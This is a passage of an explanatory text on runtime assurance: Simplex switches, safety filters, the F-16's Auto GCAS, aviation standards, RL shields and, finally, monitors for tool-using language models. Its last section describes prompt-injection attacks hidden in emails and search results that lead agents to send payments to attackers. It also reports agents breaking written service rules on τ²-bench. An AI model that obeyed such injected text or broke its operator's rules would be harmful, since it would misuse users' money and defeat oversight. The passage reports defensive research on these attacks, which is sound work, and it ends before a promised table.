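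The table compares the switch with two filters when the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the planner outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². Each entry is the acceleration applied to the car, in m/s², and α is in 1/s.

| Free distance | Simplex switch | Filter with α = 10 | Filter with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 45 m | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 35 m | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| 27 m | −8 | 0 | −7.2 |
| 26 m | −8 | −4 | −7.6 |
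| 25 m | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The filter with α = 1 brakes gently at first, but it starts to interfere below 50 m, when the car still has twice the road it needs to stop. With α = 10, the filter waits almost as long as the switch and then has to brake hard within a few metres. (The condition assumes that the filter adjusts the command continuously. With only ten checks a second, the α = 10 filter would allow full acceleration at 27.50 m, about a centimetre too late, so a real filter needs a small extra margin.)

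Researchers disagree about which design chatters. Hobbs and colleagues recommend filters as a cure, since a filter's output varies smoothly while a switch jumps between two commands. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists chattering among the filter's faults, because small fluctuations near the edge can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. The car example suggests that both are right and that the size of α matters. Near 27 m, an error of 10 cm in the measured distance changes the filter's command by 0.4 m/s² if α is 10 and by 0.04 m/s² if α is 1. Near the switch's threshold, an error of 1 cm can change the command by 10 m/s². Engineers can therefore reduce a filter's chattering by choosing a smaller α, but the filter then intervenes earlier.

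The designs also need different models. A switch needs to predict one step under the planner and then the machine's behaviour under a single known fallback. A filter needs a suitable *h*, which can be hard to find. The free distance *d* would not work for the car, because it changes at the rate −*v*. That rate does not contain *a*, so the condition would place no limit on the acceleration. Engineers must also show that the machine can always satisfy the condition with the power and brakes it has. Jäger and colleagues call this an open problem for nonlinear machines with limited controls. If the filter finds no permitted command, or finds one too late, the machine has no guarantee. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise giving a filter a fallback controller as well, although the basic method does not require one.

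A third option is to blend the two controllers' commands, with more weight on the fallback as danger approaches. This is smoother than a switch but hard to prove safe, because the two commands can cancel each other. If the planner steers left around a tree and the fallback steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into the tree.

Jäger and colleagues chose Simplex for a small wheeled robot because its computer had little power to spare. Their switch decides in 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, less than a tenth of the time between commands. To make the switch less conservative, they gave it several fallback controllers and made it compute the recoverable region for the current situation. The switch kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when the planner was a neural network trained by imitation.

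A fallback must also recover the machine in time. Adhikary and Dey (2026) argue in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing fallbacks guarantee only that the machine will recover eventually, and only from a small region of states. Their method builds a recovery deadline into the design and looks for the largest region from which the fallback can meet that deadline.

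### Checking the fallback at run time

Simplex needs a fallback that engineers have verified in advance, and for many machines nobody knows how to build one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. In their design, the monitor checks each plan that the fallback produces, so the fallback can be a neural network or even contain errors. The monitor always stores one complete plan that it has already found safe. At every step:

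1. The planner proposes a command.
2. The fallback proposes a plan that starts with this command and ends in a state where the machine can safely remain.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If every state along the way is safe, this plan replaces the stored one.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor deletes that command from the plan.

For the car, a plan might be to accelerate for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a standstill. With 30 m free, the plan passes and the car accelerates. When a later plan of this kind fails the check, the monitor discards it and the car begins the braking already included in the last safe plan, so the monitor doesn't have to compute a new response in an emergency.

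The machine follows a safe plan at every step, whatever the planner and the fallback do. It starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces a plan only with another safe one. After the machine carries out the first command of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe. This proof assumes that the monitor's check is correct and that its model covers everything the real machine might do.

A monitor that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. If the planner's commands are always recoverable, and the fallback and the monitor never miss a safe plan that exists, every command the planner issues takes effect.

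Simulated tests of the design used robots that start around a circle and have to cross to the opposite side. In a run with seven robots, the fallback produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the robots followed the previous plan to safety. In a run with twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten plans. All twelve robots still arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units; the required minimum was 1.7.

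The second test used simulated F-16 fighter jets flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of ACAS Xu covers encounters between two aircraft, and the researchers adapted the system to larger groups. The table shows the smallest distance between any two jets. Under Black-Box Simplex, the jets had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

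| Number of jets | Neural networks alone | With Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four jets, the neural networks were safe both with and without Black-Box Simplex, but on their own they forced the jets into wide detours. Black-Box Simplex let the jets fly closer to their intended routes. The fifteen jets flew in something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

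The monitor's checks require computation during flight. A laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. The controllers chose new commands every two seconds. In that time, the laptop could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for fifteen jets if it handled them one after another, while a jet needs almost two minutes to cross the circle. Faster hardware would help, and a late check does not endanger the aircraft, because they continue with the stored plan. But if checks are often late, the planner's commands are rarely used. The simulated jets also behaved exactly as the monitor predicted. For the robots, the researchers tried checks that allow for uncertainty. These took about two milliseconds with seven robots, whose equations of motion are much simpler than a jet's.

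### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The United States Air Force has used a monitor of this kind on its F-16s since 2014, with a human pilot as the planner. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, prevents pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities. They can happen when a pilot loses consciousness in a tight turn, becomes disoriented or concentrates too hard on a target.

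*F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) describes a system that combines a digital terrain map with the aircraft's position and velocity. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began its recovery manoeuvre immediately. If that path, plus a safety buffer, meets the terrain, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground. The designers chose a single fixed manoeuvre because they could verify it in advance and pilots already knew it from training.

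Hobbs and colleagues list the requirements in order of priority: the system must first do no harm, then not interfere with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots may switch off a system that interferes, and it then can't prevent any. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do this. Uber, for example, had disabled emergency braking on the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

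To find out when an automatic pull-up would be unwelcome, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still cleared the ground, and derived a limit of 1.5 seconds from the results. If Auto GCAS waits until less than 1.5 seconds remain, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the system does not interfere.

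The system must also stay inactive during landing, during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one themselves or turn the system off. For low flying, they can select a mode with smaller buffers and less protection. The designers thus accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes, because they expected pilots to reject it without these limits and controls.

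In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor, in another jet, shouted over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third shout, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In two other incidents, over a Nevada test range, Auto GCAS engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Popular Science reports that both pilots had passed out and regained consciousness during the pull-up.

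Counts of the aircraft saved differ, probably because they come from different dates. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. These counts don't come from a controlled trial, but it is hard to see what else would have saved an unconscious pilot in a dive. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but that figure is not a count of actual saves.

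The F-16 record is good evidence for the switch, the fallback and the timing of the takeover, but weaker evidence about learned planners. A trained pilot rarely flies at the edge of the recoverable region, while a neural network might do so constantly if that improved its results. Researchers often include the monitor, or *shield*, when training such networks.

### A fighter flown by machine learning

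The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it. In December 2022, DARPA, the American military's research agency, and the Air Force began flying it with machine-learning pilots. A safety pilot was on board to take over if necessary. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems, but the aircraft did not behave exactly as it had in simulation. This difference matters for any monitor that relies on a simulated model.

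In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks. The team started with defensive manoeuvres to build confidence in the aircraft's safety before moving on to attacks, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). The jets passed within 2,000 feet of each other, nose to nose, at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

In the early simulated dogfights, an AI pilot could win with a turn that would have overloaded a real airframe, because no rule prohibited it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the team added structural limits before the first live flights. If those limits only shaped the AI's training, they were not a monitor, because nothing outside the AI enforced them. The two pilots aboard the X-62A did act as a monitor. In the 21 flights before the live dogfights, they switched between different AI programs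 and never had to take control away from the AI.

That record is encouraging, but 21 flights are few, and a safety pilot who never intervenes has not shown that an intervention would have worked. The flights do show the practical appeal of enforcing safety outside the planner. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where it flew. Engineers who proved a learned planner safe would have to repeat the proof after each change to it. Hobbs and colleagues note that if a monitor assumes nothing about the planner, engineers can change the planner without redoing the safety proof.

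### What aviation standards ask

Before an aircraft flies, aviation authorities normally want evidence that its developers rigorously specified, wrote and tested each piece of critical software. For passenger aircraft, the most serious failures must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. No one can yet produce such evidence for a large neural network. The standards body ASTM International offers another route in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21. It revises a 2017 standard, and ASTM lists it as active. The standard was written for unmanned aircraft, but it states that parts of it may also suit aircraft with pilots.

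The standard calls the unverified component a "complex function". Designers must surround it with a monitor, a switch, at least one fallback and an "input manager", which checks sensor data before the monitor or fallback uses it. Without this check, a false altitude reading could cause the monitor to trigger a recovery that flies the aircraft into a hillside, even if the maneuver is executed correctly.

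Designers must define an inner boundary that triggers the fallback when crossed (the 27.51 m threshold in the braking example) and an outer boundary whose crossing means the whole arrangement has failed (the wall). They must account for every delay between a sensor reading and the end of the recovery, such as the 0.1 seconds until the car monitor's next check. They must also prevent harmful jolts during the switch and make sure that exactly one controller is in charge at any time.

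Another requirement concerns *coverage*. Designers work out the conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and those in which the fallback can keep the aircraft safe, and they may use the system only where the two overlap. For example, if the monitor works at any speed but the fallback works only below 100 knots, the aircraft has to stay below 100 knots, however well the planner flies above it.

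In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe the work on revising the standard and explain that the monitor and the fallback, though small, need the level of assurance that the guarded component's job demands. If aviation rules demand the highest level for a job done by a neural network, the monitor, the switch and the fallback must all reach that level. The standard thus moves the burden of proof from the network to the parts around it, where engineers have a better chance of meeting it.

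The standard only recommends that designers avoid frequent switching, keep false alarms acceptably rare and not use a monitor to excuse a badly designed planner. It sets no maximum rate for false alarms and leaves the figure to each aircraft's specification. When ASTM published the standard, no accepted official guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such components, so a designer who followed every requirement still had to persuade the aviation authority.

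## How is a learned policy kept within safe limits?

The aviation standard treats the guarded component as finished, but a neural network can also do damage while it is still learning. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. Engineers can penalize crashes heavily, but the agent has to crash to learn from the penalty, and even long training doesn't guarantee that the crashes will stop.

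Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, used a monitor called a *shield* to restrict an agent's actions throughout training and afterwards. They adapted it from a shield that some of them had devised two years earlier for systems that do not learn. A program computes the shield from safety rules and a rough model of the agent's surroundings.

### A game against the environment

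One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

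The program treats this as a game between two players. The environment picks the next water level, within the model's limits, and the system picks "open" or "close". The system loses if it ever breaks a rule. The program then finds the *winning region*, which contains every state from which the system can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that keep the game inside this region.

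For the tank, the agent therefore may not open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100. The agent also may not close the valve when the level is below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could then empty the tank. The game has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second.

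The calculation resembles Ramadge and Wonham's algorithm, with the environment's moves as the uncontrollable events. But it has no marker states, so a shield does not guarantee that the agent can still finish its task.

The model can be much simpler than the real environment. It can leave out how the tank's heater uses energy, for example, because energy use has no bearing on overflow. But it must include everything that could happen to the water level. If water ever flows in at 3 litres a second, a rate the model doesn't allow for, the shield's guarantee no longer holds. A vaguer model also makes the shield stricter, because more environments fit it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every action the shield blocks, some environment that fits the model would give that action a real chance of leading to a violation, whatever the agent did next.

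### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or after the agent chooses, by replacing an unsafe action with a safe one. With the list, the agent learns in an environment with fewer actions. Learning algorithms that are guaranteed to find the best policy eventually will therefore find the best one the shield allows, as long as the agent can observe the shield's state as well as its surroundings.

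Correction has the practical advantage of working with a finished policy, even one not designed for a shield. The basic version substitutes an arbitrary safe action, so Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank its actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. A safety filter instead looks for the safe action nearest to the one the policy proposed.

Correction also complicates learning, because the action the agent chose never took effect. Suppose it chooses "open" at 95 litres and the shield closes the valve instead. If the agent credits "open" with the reward that followed, it learns that "open" is a good choice at 95 litres. If it receives a penalty instead, it has a reason to avoid "open", but its final policy may still choose it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that, in both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training.

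They tested shields in four simulated settings:

- In two small grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured areas without hitting walls, lingering on bombs or colliding with another robot. The shielded agents never broke a rule and tended to learn faster. In the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrections found the best route.
- A car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training. With one, it never crashed and learned faster.
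- In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but not surface early without having rescued any divers. The shield prevented all violations and left the agent's score about the same.
- In the water tank, agents with and without a shield both found the best policy, but the shielded agents found it much sooner.

The proof guarantees that no violations occur if the model is correct, so their absence was expected. The results are more informative about learning, which the shield never slowed and usually sped up. But the experiments were small, and the shields had good models of their surroundings.

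### When no action is entirely safe

An ordinary shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely the violation is. In traffic, where other drivers are unpredictable, it might block almost every action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) instead allowed actions whose risk is close to the lowest available. They modelled the surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. Software can then calculate how likely the agent is to stay safe after each action if it makes the safest choices from then on.

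Suppose the safest action gives a 0.99 chance of avoiding a collision over the next ten steps, and the engineers choose a factor of 0.9. An action then needs a chance of at least

0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891.

The shield allows an action with a 0.95 chance of staying safe and blocks one with a 0.70 chance. If the safest action had only a 0.60 chance, the limit would drop to 0.54. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has at least one move, which a fixed limit would not guarantee.

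*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) states the rule this way. Jansen and colleagues instead compare the chances of a violation, which makes the shield much stricter for the same factor. Their shield allows an action only if the factor times its risk is no more than the lowest risk. The safest action has a risk of 0.01 and the 0.95 action has a risk of 0.05. Since 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, which is more than 0.01, the shield blocks the 0.95 action too, and would allow it only with a factor of 0.2 or less. The two rules differ most when a completely safe action exists. Comparing risks then rules out every action with any risk, while comparing chances of safety with a factor of 0.9 still allows a risk of up to 10%.

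Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. They estimated how the ghosts behave by watching them in small mazes. A full model of one maze would have about 10⁵⁰ states. Leaving out the dots, which affect the score but not the danger, reduced this to about 10¹². Even so, the largest shield, with a horizon of ten steps, took about six hours to compute. The table shows how many of the 300 training games the agent won.

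| Maze | Ghosts | Won without a shield | Won with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

Three or four ghosts could surround the agent in a way that looking ten steps ahead did not reveal in time. In the largest maze, the shield still raised the average score from −129 to 340. In a simulated warehouse, a forklift had to deliver packages without colliding with other forklifts. A shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%.

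A longer horizon is a difficult remedy because it takes more computation and errors in the model build up. Over a long enough period, the chance of a violation is also often close to one whatever the agent does.

### Small risks that add up

A limit on each action does not limit the total risk. With a factor of 0.9, each action may reduce the best remaining chance of staying safe by up to a tenth. If an agent starts at 0.99 and uses the full allowance seven times in a row, its best chance of staying safe falls to 0.99 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.47.

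In general, no shield can enforce a limit on total risk, such as 50%, and still allow every policy that keeps to it, although such a shield would be better. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* with a counterexample that has only five states. It can be pictured as a robot that a coin toss sends into a left or right corridor, where it can walk, which is safe, or run, which always ends in a crash. A policy of running only in the left corridor crashes half the time, which is within the limit, and so does a policy of running only in the right one, but a policy of running in both always crashes.

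Suppose the robot is in the left corridor and starts to run. The shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the right corridor. If the shield blocks the run, it interferes with a policy that is within the limit. If it allows the run, it must block running in the right corridor, which interferes with another policy within the limit. This problem does not arise if the permitted risk is zero, because the ordinary shield is then both safe and maximally permissive.

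Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have been as careful as possible elsewhere. It allows every policy within the limit but also some that exceed it. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst and always keeps to the limit, but in their experiments it allowed only what an ordinary shield would.

They also built shields from records of an agent's past choices. The shield adds a recorded choice to its permitted list only if the riskiest policy the list would then allow is still within the limit. If the first record shows the robot running left, the shield will permit that from then on and never permit running right. These shields kept the total risk within the limit and allowed much more than the pessimistic shield, although they can need many records. They must also update only between runs. If the shield updated during a run, it could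 permit whichever direction the coin sent the robot, and the robot would always crash.

All these guarantees depend on the model's probabilities, and engineers often don't know them. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield whose model is learned. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies shields to agents that learn from existing data instead of by trial and error.

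### What an agent learns under a shield

Training under a shield is safer, but it changes what the agent learns. An agent that never crashes gets no direct experience of what causes crashes. It may also learn dangerous tactics, since the shield prevents most of their harmful consequences.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, examined this by removing the shield after training in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by being the first to eat all the apples of its own colour or by cutting off the other snake. The shield calculates the risks of the next turn while the snake is moving along a corridor, which avoids the hours of advance computation that Pac-Man needed. Calculating the risks 17 steps ahead never took more than a second.

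The researchers trained four versions of a neural-network agent. One had no shield, and one had a shield that blocked actions with a collision risk above 1%. The other two had shields with limits of 1% and 50%, and also received a penalty for every blocked action. Each version then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
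|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| Shield, 1% limit, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield, 50% limit, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

All four agents played about equally well with a shield in place. Without it, the agent that had trained unprotected was clearly the best. It had 43 fewer wins than with the shield, while the three that had trained with a shield had between 143 and 208 fewer, so those three had come to depend on the corrections.

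Penalties helped but did not make up the difference. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the agent was penalized for a choice that might lead to a crash some steps later, which is harder to learn from than the crash itself. The same pattern appeared on another map with an agent whose rewards encouraged caution, but all of these results come from a single game and may not generalize.

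Altered incentives may also have affected the agents' tactics. All three agents that trained under a shield concentrated on cutting off the other snake instead of collecting apples. The rewards encouraged this tactic, but it requires getting close to the opponent, which is much less dangerous with a shield. But a shield can also make an agent too timid. In the experiment with the cautious agent, the 1% limit sometimes kept it away from apples, and the opponent finished first.

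A company shouldn't train a robot under a shield and then remove the shield to save computing power, because the robot could end up more dangerous than if it had been trained without one. Some researchers instead disable the shield gradually during training, so that the agent learns to imitate it.

### Learning from interventions

The *Neural Simplex Architecture* uses interventions to improve the policy after deployment. As in ordinary Simplex, the fallback takes over when the neural network issues a dangerous command. The system then retrains the network on the situations that led to the intervention, to make it less likely to repeat the command. Once the machine is out of danger, the switch returns control to the retrained network. Because the switch can still hand control to the fallback, a mistake in retraining can reduce performance but not safety.

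Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synergistic Simplex* that in this design the fallback's side passes only limited information to the network, and only about low-level control. Retraining also faces the difficulty seen in Snake, since the network has to learn from crashes that did not happen. But the monitor stays in place here, so the network's dependence on it is less of a problem.

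A network that keeps changing needs a monitor it cannot disrupt. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran a neural controller under Linux and put the monitor and the fallback in a separate real-time system on the same chip. A *hypervisor*, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual ones, kept the two systems apart. If the Linux side is hacked or delivers a command too late, the monitor can still switch to the fallback.

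The researchers tried the arrangement on a pendulum and on a small wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner. For the pendulum, they computed an ellipsoid of recoverable states, as Sha had described. The rover's surroundings were too complicated for that, so its monitor enforced simple limits, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. In both cases, the fallback prevented failures caused by the neural network. The researchers also list training a network directly on the physical machine as a benefit of the design.

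### Can the journey still be completed?

Shields do not guarantee that the agent can finish its task, and neither do most monitors for cars. A self-driving car might miss a required stop, or take a detour that uses too much fuel, without coming close to a collision. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor for this kind of failure. Before the car carries out a high-level command, the monitor predicts the next steps and checks at each one whether the car is safe and whether it can still reach its remaining checkpoints and its goal within its fuel budget without entering a restricted area. If either check fails, the car slows down and keeps to its lane. The second check resembles the nonblocking condition in supervisory control, but it covers only a limited number of predicted steps.

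Tsai and Hariri tested the monitor in a driving simulator by inserting faults into the planner's commands. Some faults made the car skip a checkpoint, some sent it towards a restricted area, and some delayed it until it could no longer finish. They ran each arrangement in the table on 108 journeys with the same traffic and faults.

| Monitor | Journeys completed | Detection rate for mission failures | Average fallback interventions |
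|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Collision avoidance (ORCA) | 40% | 0% | 49.6 |
| Predicts driving safety only | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Checks the mission's current state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Predicts safety and the mission | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The success rates have a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points, so only the last row clearly stands out. The zeros in the third column are unsurprising, because Tsai and Hariri chose faults that need not cause any danger on the road, and four of the arrangements had no information about the mission. The fifth row is a more useful comparison because that monitor also checked the mission, but it checked only the current state and often stepped in after the journey had become hard to save. Most of the improvement came from prediction, as it does in the water tank.

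The new monitor took only 0.08 milliseconds per step, but more than a quarter of the journeys still failed. The planner in the main test followed fixed rules. A smaller test, with 36 journeys per arrangement, instead used a neural network already trained for motorway driving. Without a monitor, the network did not solve the problem either.

### Learned and verified perception

A monitor can only check what it can detect. In Seaquest, the agent received only the screen image, while the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. A real car has no simulator to read from and usually relies on neural networks to recognise obstacles. If the monitor relies on the same networks, it and the planner can miss the same pedestrian.

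An earlier design, *Perception Simplex*, gives the monitor its own obstacle detector, which consists of a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm that groups the measured points into objects. Researchers proved that the algorithm detects any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it must be for detection to be guaranteed. Engineers can use this condition to calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the neural network misses an obstacle that the monitor detects, the monitor brings the car to a full stop, which is safe but crude because it is the only response available.

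In the design by Bansal and colleagues, when the monitor rejects an action, it tells the learned policy which limits the action would have broken, and the policy computes a new action. The monitor checks the new action too, and uses the fallback only if that action also fails. The car therefore carries out only actions that have passed the check or come from the fallback. The safety proof assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action and that the fallback always has a safe action available.

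Bansal and colleagues also let the monitor use a neural network's estimate of where the lanes are, which safety standards normally prohibit. Knowing the lanes could, for example, keep the car from stopping for a vehicle parked beside the road. They justify the exception with a graph of which functions depend on which. Lane detection and obstacle detection may read the same sensors, but neither uses the other's output, so a mistake in one does not pass to the other. They derive conditions under which the monitor can use such an independent function and keep the guarantees of Perception Simplex, and they report that doing so improves performance.

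The weak point is that both functions use the same sensors. Glare or dirt could disrupt both at once, even though neither function depends on the other, and a wrong lane boundary could make a real obstacle appear to be outside the car's path. Engineers would need separate evidence that such failures are rare.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that vehicles and robots using large language and vision models have a Simplex layer that intervenes through a shield or a switch. They add that perception software should report its level of confidence, and report "unknown" when it cannot identify something. A monitor that receives "unknown" can slow the car, but a wrong answer reported with high confidence gives it no reason to intervene.

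## How can a monitor govern a language model that acts through tools?

A language model that acts through tools is in one way easier to monitor than a car. The model writes each action as a structured request that has no effect until other software carries it out, while a car's monitor must judge from imperfect sensors whether the road ahead is clear. But the request can contain almost any text, and the model may have written it after reading a message from an attacker.

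### Tool calls as events

In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, a tool call is controllable and its result is not, as in the refund example. Gu and Zhu also treat the model's messages and the notes it saves to memory as controllable, and human decisions, incoming messages and outside incidents as uncontrollable. A reviewer's decision is uncontrollable because the system has to stay safe whether the reviewer approves or rejects. When several agents work together, Xiao and colleagues treat the other agents' actions as part of each agent's environment.

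To keep the system safe, engineers model the workflow rather than the language model. The language model acts as the operator, choosing among the enabled events. If the monitor refuses a proposed action, the language model may propose another, which requires another round of computation.

The monitor must receive reports even of events it cannot prevent. Tool results come back through the software that ran the call, and a company can accept only approvals entered through the monitor. Incidents outside these channels are harder to track. If a server failure leads the company to freeze all software releases, the monitor has no record of the freeze until someone reports it. Gu and Zhu suggest that the monitor query the source of the freeze before it allows a release.

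### From a rule to an automaton

Supervisory control theory assumes a finite set of events, but the number of possible tool calls is unlimited. ContrAgent, the monitor from the refund example, handles this with a fixed set of yes-or-no tests, called *predicates*. Some check for a tool's name, a pattern in an argument or a permission. Others compare a number, such as the number of transfers so far, with a limit. ContrAgent keeps running totals in counters outside the automaton, so the automaton doesn't need a separate state for every possible total.

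People combine the predicates into rules with *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about the order of events. Let *c* mean "the agent calls the policy-check tool", *r* "the agent calls the refund tool" and *m* "the refund is at most $42". The rule "refund only after a policy check, and never more than $42" becomes

((¬*r* U *c*) ∨ G ¬*r*) ∧ G(*r* → *m*).

U means "until" and G means "at every action". The part before ∧ holds if no refund comes before a check, or if no refund ever comes. The part after it applies the limit to every refund. A standard procedure turns the formula into an automaton, which needs two states besides the one for a violation:

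| State | Policy check | Refund up to $42 | Refund above $42 | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet checked | allow, move to "checked" | refuse | refuse | allow |
| Checked | allow | allow | refuse | allow |

Suppose the agent proposes a $40 refund, a policy check, a $50 refund and another $40 refund, in that order. The monitor refuses the first refund, allows the check, refuses the $50 refund and allows the final $40 refund.

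This rule has a gap, because *c* is true as soon as the agent calls the tool, even if the check comes back negative. To close the gap, the rule has to test the tool's result, which the environment determines.

Xiao and colleagues write each rule as a *contract* with two parts. The *assumption* states what the environment must supply, such as valid information from the policy service. The *guarantee* states what the agent must do as long as the assumption holds. ContrAgent reports which of the two failed, so the company can tell whether to investigate the agent or the policy service. Before anyone uses a set of contracts, software also tests whether they can all hold together. For example, it would flag two contracts if one allowed at most five calls to a tool and the other required more than seven.

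In practice, ContrAgent keeps only the part of the formula that still has to hold and simplifies it after each event, instead of building the whole automaton. Once the agent has called the policy check, only G(*r* → *m*) is left. The work per call therefore does not grow with the length of the session. However, ContrAgent detects a violation only when the formula simplifies to "false", which can happen late. If the remaining formula both requires an email and forbids all emails, it cannot be satisfied, but simplification alone may not reveal this until the agent tries to send one.

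The same contracts can grade finished sessions. Xiao and colleagues used them to grade recordings from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that normally checks only the final state of a database. Claude 3.7, a model from 2025, reached the right final state in all four attempts on 60% of retail tasks, 36% of airline tasks and 25% of telecom tasks. On every task, however, at least one attempt either failed or broke a written rule. Most violations were of a rule against messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed four times with no violation rises from zero to 59% for retail, 26% for airline and 19% for telecom. A live monitor would have enforced this minor rule as strictly as a limit on refunds, so companies need to decide which rules in a policy document should block an action.

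### A replay of recorded attacks

AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, hides attackers' text in the emails, calendar entries and search results that an agent reads during ordinary tasks. Xiao and colleagues took recorded runs of 22 language models on this benchmark and checked each tool call against a set of contracts.

The central rule covers actions with side effects, such as sending money. The monitor blocks such an action if its target came from a tool result, did not appear in the user's request and is not on the task's list of legitimate targets. It therefore blocks a payment to an account number that appears only in an incoming email. The rule applies whether or not the email has misled the model, and no component tries to recognise injected text.

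Across all 22 models, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. Of the attacks the monitor missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these diverted the agent from its task, and others made it give the attacker's answer in its reply. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call, but every value in it was legitimate, so the rule had no suspicious target to block.

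The table compares defences on one of the models, GPT-4o, under AgentDojo's main attack. The last row comes from the contracts, and the other attack rates are AgentDojo's published figures.

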